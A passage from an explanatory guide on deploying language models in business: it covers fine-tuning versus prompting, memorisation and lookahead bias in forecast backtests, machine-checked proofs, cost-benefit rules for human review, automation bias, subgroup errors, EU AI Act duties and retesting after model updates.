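| Also searching for better questions to ask Jev | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The 2023 guide compared small fine-tuned models with large untuned ones, partly because small teams could hardly fine-tune large models. That comparison is less relevant now because LoRA lets a team fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model in about an hour on one processor. Such a model did better here than either a small fine-tuned model or a large untuned one.

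Other recent comparisons also found that fine-tuned models classify text more accurately than general ones, with exceptions where the labels are easy to understand. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), fine-tuned local models classified 93% to 95% of 1,000 texts correctly, compared with 77% for GPT-5 and 80% for Claude Opus 4. The paper limits its conclusion to that benchmark. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models beat far larger general ones at a classification task in political science.

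Fine-tuned models largely lose their advantage over prompted ones on sentiment, where most people know what "positive" means. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but most trailed it on genre and topic, whose labels follow specific guidelines. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, given no training examples, scored about the same as a fine-tuned model on Nepali sentiment.

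Paying for a stronger general model may not improve results. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on classifying replies to misinformation on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 out of a perfect 1, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50.

Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough. A company therefore has to test a prompt on a labelled sample, which costs little (Jev's median price was $0.05 per 1,000 items). It can also combine a small classifier with a large language model. The system in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* sent only the classifier's uncertain cases to the large model, and came within about 2% of the large model's accuracy in half the time.

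### Conditions that make a model unsuitable

Some uses of a language model are a bad idea even when it is the most accurate option. Most of the conditions below can change, so they are as often reasons to fix a problem first as reasons to give up on using a model.

A model should not answer from memory when the fact is rare or changes often, such as the current price of a subsidised medicine. It is reasonable to use a model for such questions once a search reliably finds the right document.

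Models are also a poor choice when the right answer differs from the usual one and nobody checks the exceptions. Suppose a law firm has a model summarise leases, and one lease makes the landlord responsible for repairs that tenants nearly always pay for. A model that always lists these repairs as the tenant's responsibility would score well on a test set of typical leases, but it would get this clause wrong, which is the one the client most needs to know about. The firm can test for this with contrast pairs, by reversing such clauses and checking whether the summaries change to match.

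An irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records or sending a large payment, should not depend on a single model output, because it leaves no time to notice a mistake. Asking the model again offers little protection against a spurious bias. A waiting period, or confirmation by someone who looks at the original request, makes the action safer.

Language models used to make decisions about people should be audited, and an employer cannot do this if a vendor supplies only finished scores. The employer has to be able to run the model on many pairs of applications that differ in one detail. It would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a racial bias like GPT-3.5-turbo's in the hiring audit described earlier. It could produce that many from a small set of real applications by editing the names.

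A team with no representative test data cannot estimate how often its model will fail. Teams often lack this data when a product or market is new. People can do the work at first while the model runs alongside them, with its answers recorded but not used. This produces a test set from the setting where the model will be used, but it delays the savings from using the model.

The last condition concerns test data that look representative but contain events the model may remember.

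### Forecasts of things that have already happened

A backtest measures how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. For example, an analyst might ask a model to predict share prices for 2022 from the news of the time, then compare its answers with the actual prices. If the training text included those prices, the model can answer correctly from memory, without any forecasting skill. Memory then works like a shortcut, improving results throughout the test period without helping the model predict next month's prices.

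Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, call this problem lookahead bias. In a 2026 presentation of the work, Gao and colleagues give the example of a headline from 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. Kodak's share price rose 318% the day after the headline. When asked whether the news was good for the shares, a model answered "good" with a confidence of 1.0. The answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned that a loan helps a company or had learned of the famous price jump in training.

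As a precaution, analysts usually test only on dates after the developer's stated knowledge cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if it were a past date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all three precautions with 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026 about the American economy, large companies' share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

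Each fact had four multiple-choice prompts. One asked only for the value, such as inflation in June 2023. Two others listed every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess or prediction. The fourth added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023."

A model can easily guess some facts without remembering them. Repeating last month's figure gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues excluded those facts when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. Random guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

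| Model | Right when asked for the value | Claimed to know | Right on facts it claimed not to know | Claimed to know, no date → past date | Right, no date → past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

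Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date almost eliminated its claims to know the outcome, but had no real effect on its accuracy. It answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) also found that instructions to respect a past date do not prevent recall.

The gap between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is somewhat too large, because its claims of knowledge were measured on all 2,226 facts and its accuracy only on the 1,340 harder ones. On the harder facts alone, the study's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. A claim not to know may also just mean that the model was unsure, but even an uncertain memory raises the score in a backtest. Qian and colleagues found that, among the facts GPT-5 claimed not to know, it still got 75% right for the period before its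 knowledge cutoff and 33% for the period after.

They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015 to 2020 accuracy. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. For Llama-3.3-70B it was mid-2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff. Starting a backtest after the stated cutoff would therefore have excluded remembered outcomes, although for Llama it would also have excluded over two years of usable data. This is the only one of the three precautions that these results support, and it cannot be used for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no published cutoff.

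With a past date declared, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time before its knowledge ended and 39% of the time afterwards. An analyst who tested it on the earlier period would expect it to forecast more than twice as well as it does. Trading results show a similar fall. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. (The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's return above that of a safe investment by how much its returns vary.)

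Such a fall need not come entirely from memory, because markets may have been harder to predict in the later period. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate remembered outcomes from skill. Gao and colleagues instead estimate how likely each prompt is to have appeared in the training text, and check whether forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is higher. A clear link is evidence of lookahead bias, but finding no link is weaker evidence against it, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that any memorisation researchers detect is only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

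Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a fixed date. This would solve the problem if the models were good enough, but those Qian and colleagues tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance on dates both before and after their cutoffs. For now, an analyst has to either test on a period after the model's cutoff, with a margin, or record forecasts and wait for the outcomes. The same applies to tests on old court rulings, elections or published medical cases, because the training data may also include their outcomes.

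### Work that someone can check

A model's shortcuts matter much less when someone can check its output without relying on the model, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

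About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers did. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A sign error that breaks an argument cannot pass such a check. A proof that passes is valid even if the model found it through a lucky association.

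The check applies only to the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that it covered the whole conjecture.

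Most checks outside mathematics are less complete. A programmer can test a program, but it may still fail on inputs the tests leave out. A researcher can look up every reference in a literature review, which catches invented sources but not missing ones. These checks are still useful because they take much less effort than doing the work. Screening job applicants has no comparable check, since an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

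### Weighing the savings against the errors

Between work that a computer can check and work that nobody can check lie many ordinary tasks where a model saves money and sometimes makes costly mistakes. A simple rule for these compares the two. Let S be what the model saves on each case, R the cost of a human review, e the model's error rate, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and L the cost of an error that gets through. The average gain per case is then

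S − R − e(1 − d)L.

Suppose a company uses a model that saves $20 a case but errs in 3% of cases, and each error costs $1,000. Without review, errors cost an average of 0.03 × $1,000 = $30 a case, so the company loses an average of $10 a case by using the model. A review that costs $5 a case and catches 80% of the errors reduces their average cost to $6 a case. The company then gains an average of $20 − $5 − $6 = $9 a case.

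The error rate in this calculation is an estimate. If it comes from 9 errors in 300 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%. The gain with review would then be $3.80, and at an error rate of 7.5% there would be no gain. A company should do the calculation with both the measured rate and the high end of the range.

The rule also holds only if the $20 already accounts for the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves. If it doesn't, and people err in 1% of cases at the same cost, using the model avoids another $10 of losses per case. It would then break even without review and gain $19 with it. Leaving out people's errors can therefore lead a company to reject a model that would have reduced the total number of mistakes.

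A company needs much stronger evidence that a model is reliable when errors are rare but disastrous, or when the model's actions cannot be undone. If an error costs $100,000 and everything else stays the same, the model has to err in fewer than 0.075% of cases to be worth using. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 4,000 test cases with no errors. A company that cannot test on that scale has no basis for letting the model act, even if the model made no errors on a few hundred cases.

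### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The $9 gain depends on the reviewer catching 80% of the errors, and it falls to zero if the reviewer catches only 50%. Experiments in which people see a computer's suggestion before they decide give reason to doubt that reviewers will catch 80%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

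If reviewers caught errors at those rates, the company in the example would lose $9 a case with inexperienced reviewers and about $1 with experienced ones. The scan results are only indirect evidence of how well people review a language model's answers, and some scans were hard enough that the radiologists would have made mistakes without any suggestion. But the results show that neither expertise nor a formal review step guarantees that reviewers will catch a large share of errors.

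People also adopt a system's preferences when they screen job applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people hiring recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without a biased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time, so having a person make the final decision would not have removed the bias.

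A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some among the cases they see. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, the true rate is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths, which is precise enough for the example above. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer will spot nonsense more easily than a plausible answer based on the usual association, which the reviewer may share.

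The same exercise should count false alarms, where reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they do this to one correct answer in a hundred, and each change also costs $1,000, false alarms add $9.70 a case and wipe out the gain. Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer would make them more independent, but it costs about as much as not using the model.

Many companies save money by having people review only the cases where the model's confidence is low, but this doesn't work on every task. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 45.5% of the posts in the hate speech dataset, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. If people had reviewed only the remaining posts, they would never have seen the wrong answers on about 15% of all posts. Šuppa and Kopčan looked at six test sets where Jev was less accurate than the published method.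 On three of them, skipping low-confidence cases usually raised Jev's accuracy to the published level. On the other three, no confidence threshold did.

### A subgroup can reverse the result

An average error rate can hide a group of cases on which the model loses money. Suppose 10% of the cases in the example contain a cue that misleads the model, and the model is wrong on 12% of those cases and 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 3%, and reviewers still catch 80% of all errors.

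| Cases | Share | Error rate | Errors left after review | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 90% | 2% | 0.4% | $11 |
| With the cue | 10% | 12% | 2.4% | −$9 |
| All | 100% | 3% | 0.6% | $9 |

Having people handle the cases with the cue raises the company's average gain from $9.00 to $9.90. That is a small improvement for the company, but the customers in the subgroup face six times as many uncorrected errors as the others. If the subgroup is defined by race or sex, the cost to the company is also the wrong measure, because it leaves out the harm to the people concerned and the legal consequences.

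The size of the subgroup can change after the tests. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. If cases with the cue became that common, the average gain would fall from $9 to $3, and at 55% of cases it would disappear, even if the model's accuracy within each group did not change. A company can watch for this without labels by counting how often the cue appears each week.

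### What laws and providers require

A use may be illegal even if the cost rule gives a positive result. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or grade students as high-risk, with some exceptions. Organisations that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they perform, keep their logs for at least six months and tell the people affected. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A company that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose may also count as the provider of the resulting system. Providers have heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and meeting requirements for accuracy and robustness.

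The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A company planning such a use has to check which date applies.

Model providers also impose duties by contract. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and medicine without human review. For several high-risk uses, Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review outputs and the company using the model to disclose that AI was involved. These terms don't specify what share of errors the review must catch, so a company can comply and still let most errors through.

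### Retesting after an update

The figures used to decide whether to adopt a model apply to only one version of it, and a company that accesses the model over the internet doesn't control when that version changes. Facchini's audits of investment decisions found that a model's pattern of bias could change within a year even when its name stayed the same. Qian and colleagues excluded one model from their study because they could not verify which version the service was running.

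Some answers change even without an update. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) differed. A company can measure a similar baseline by running its test twice before an update. If 3% of the answers then change after the update, ordinary variation may explain it, but if 10% change, someone should check which groups of cases are affected, because a new version can be better on average and worse on the cases with a misleading cue.

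Updating the model can also invalidate a backtest. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, so a test period that came after the old model's training cutoff may fall before the new one's. The new model may then appear to forecast better only because it has memorized more of the outcomes.
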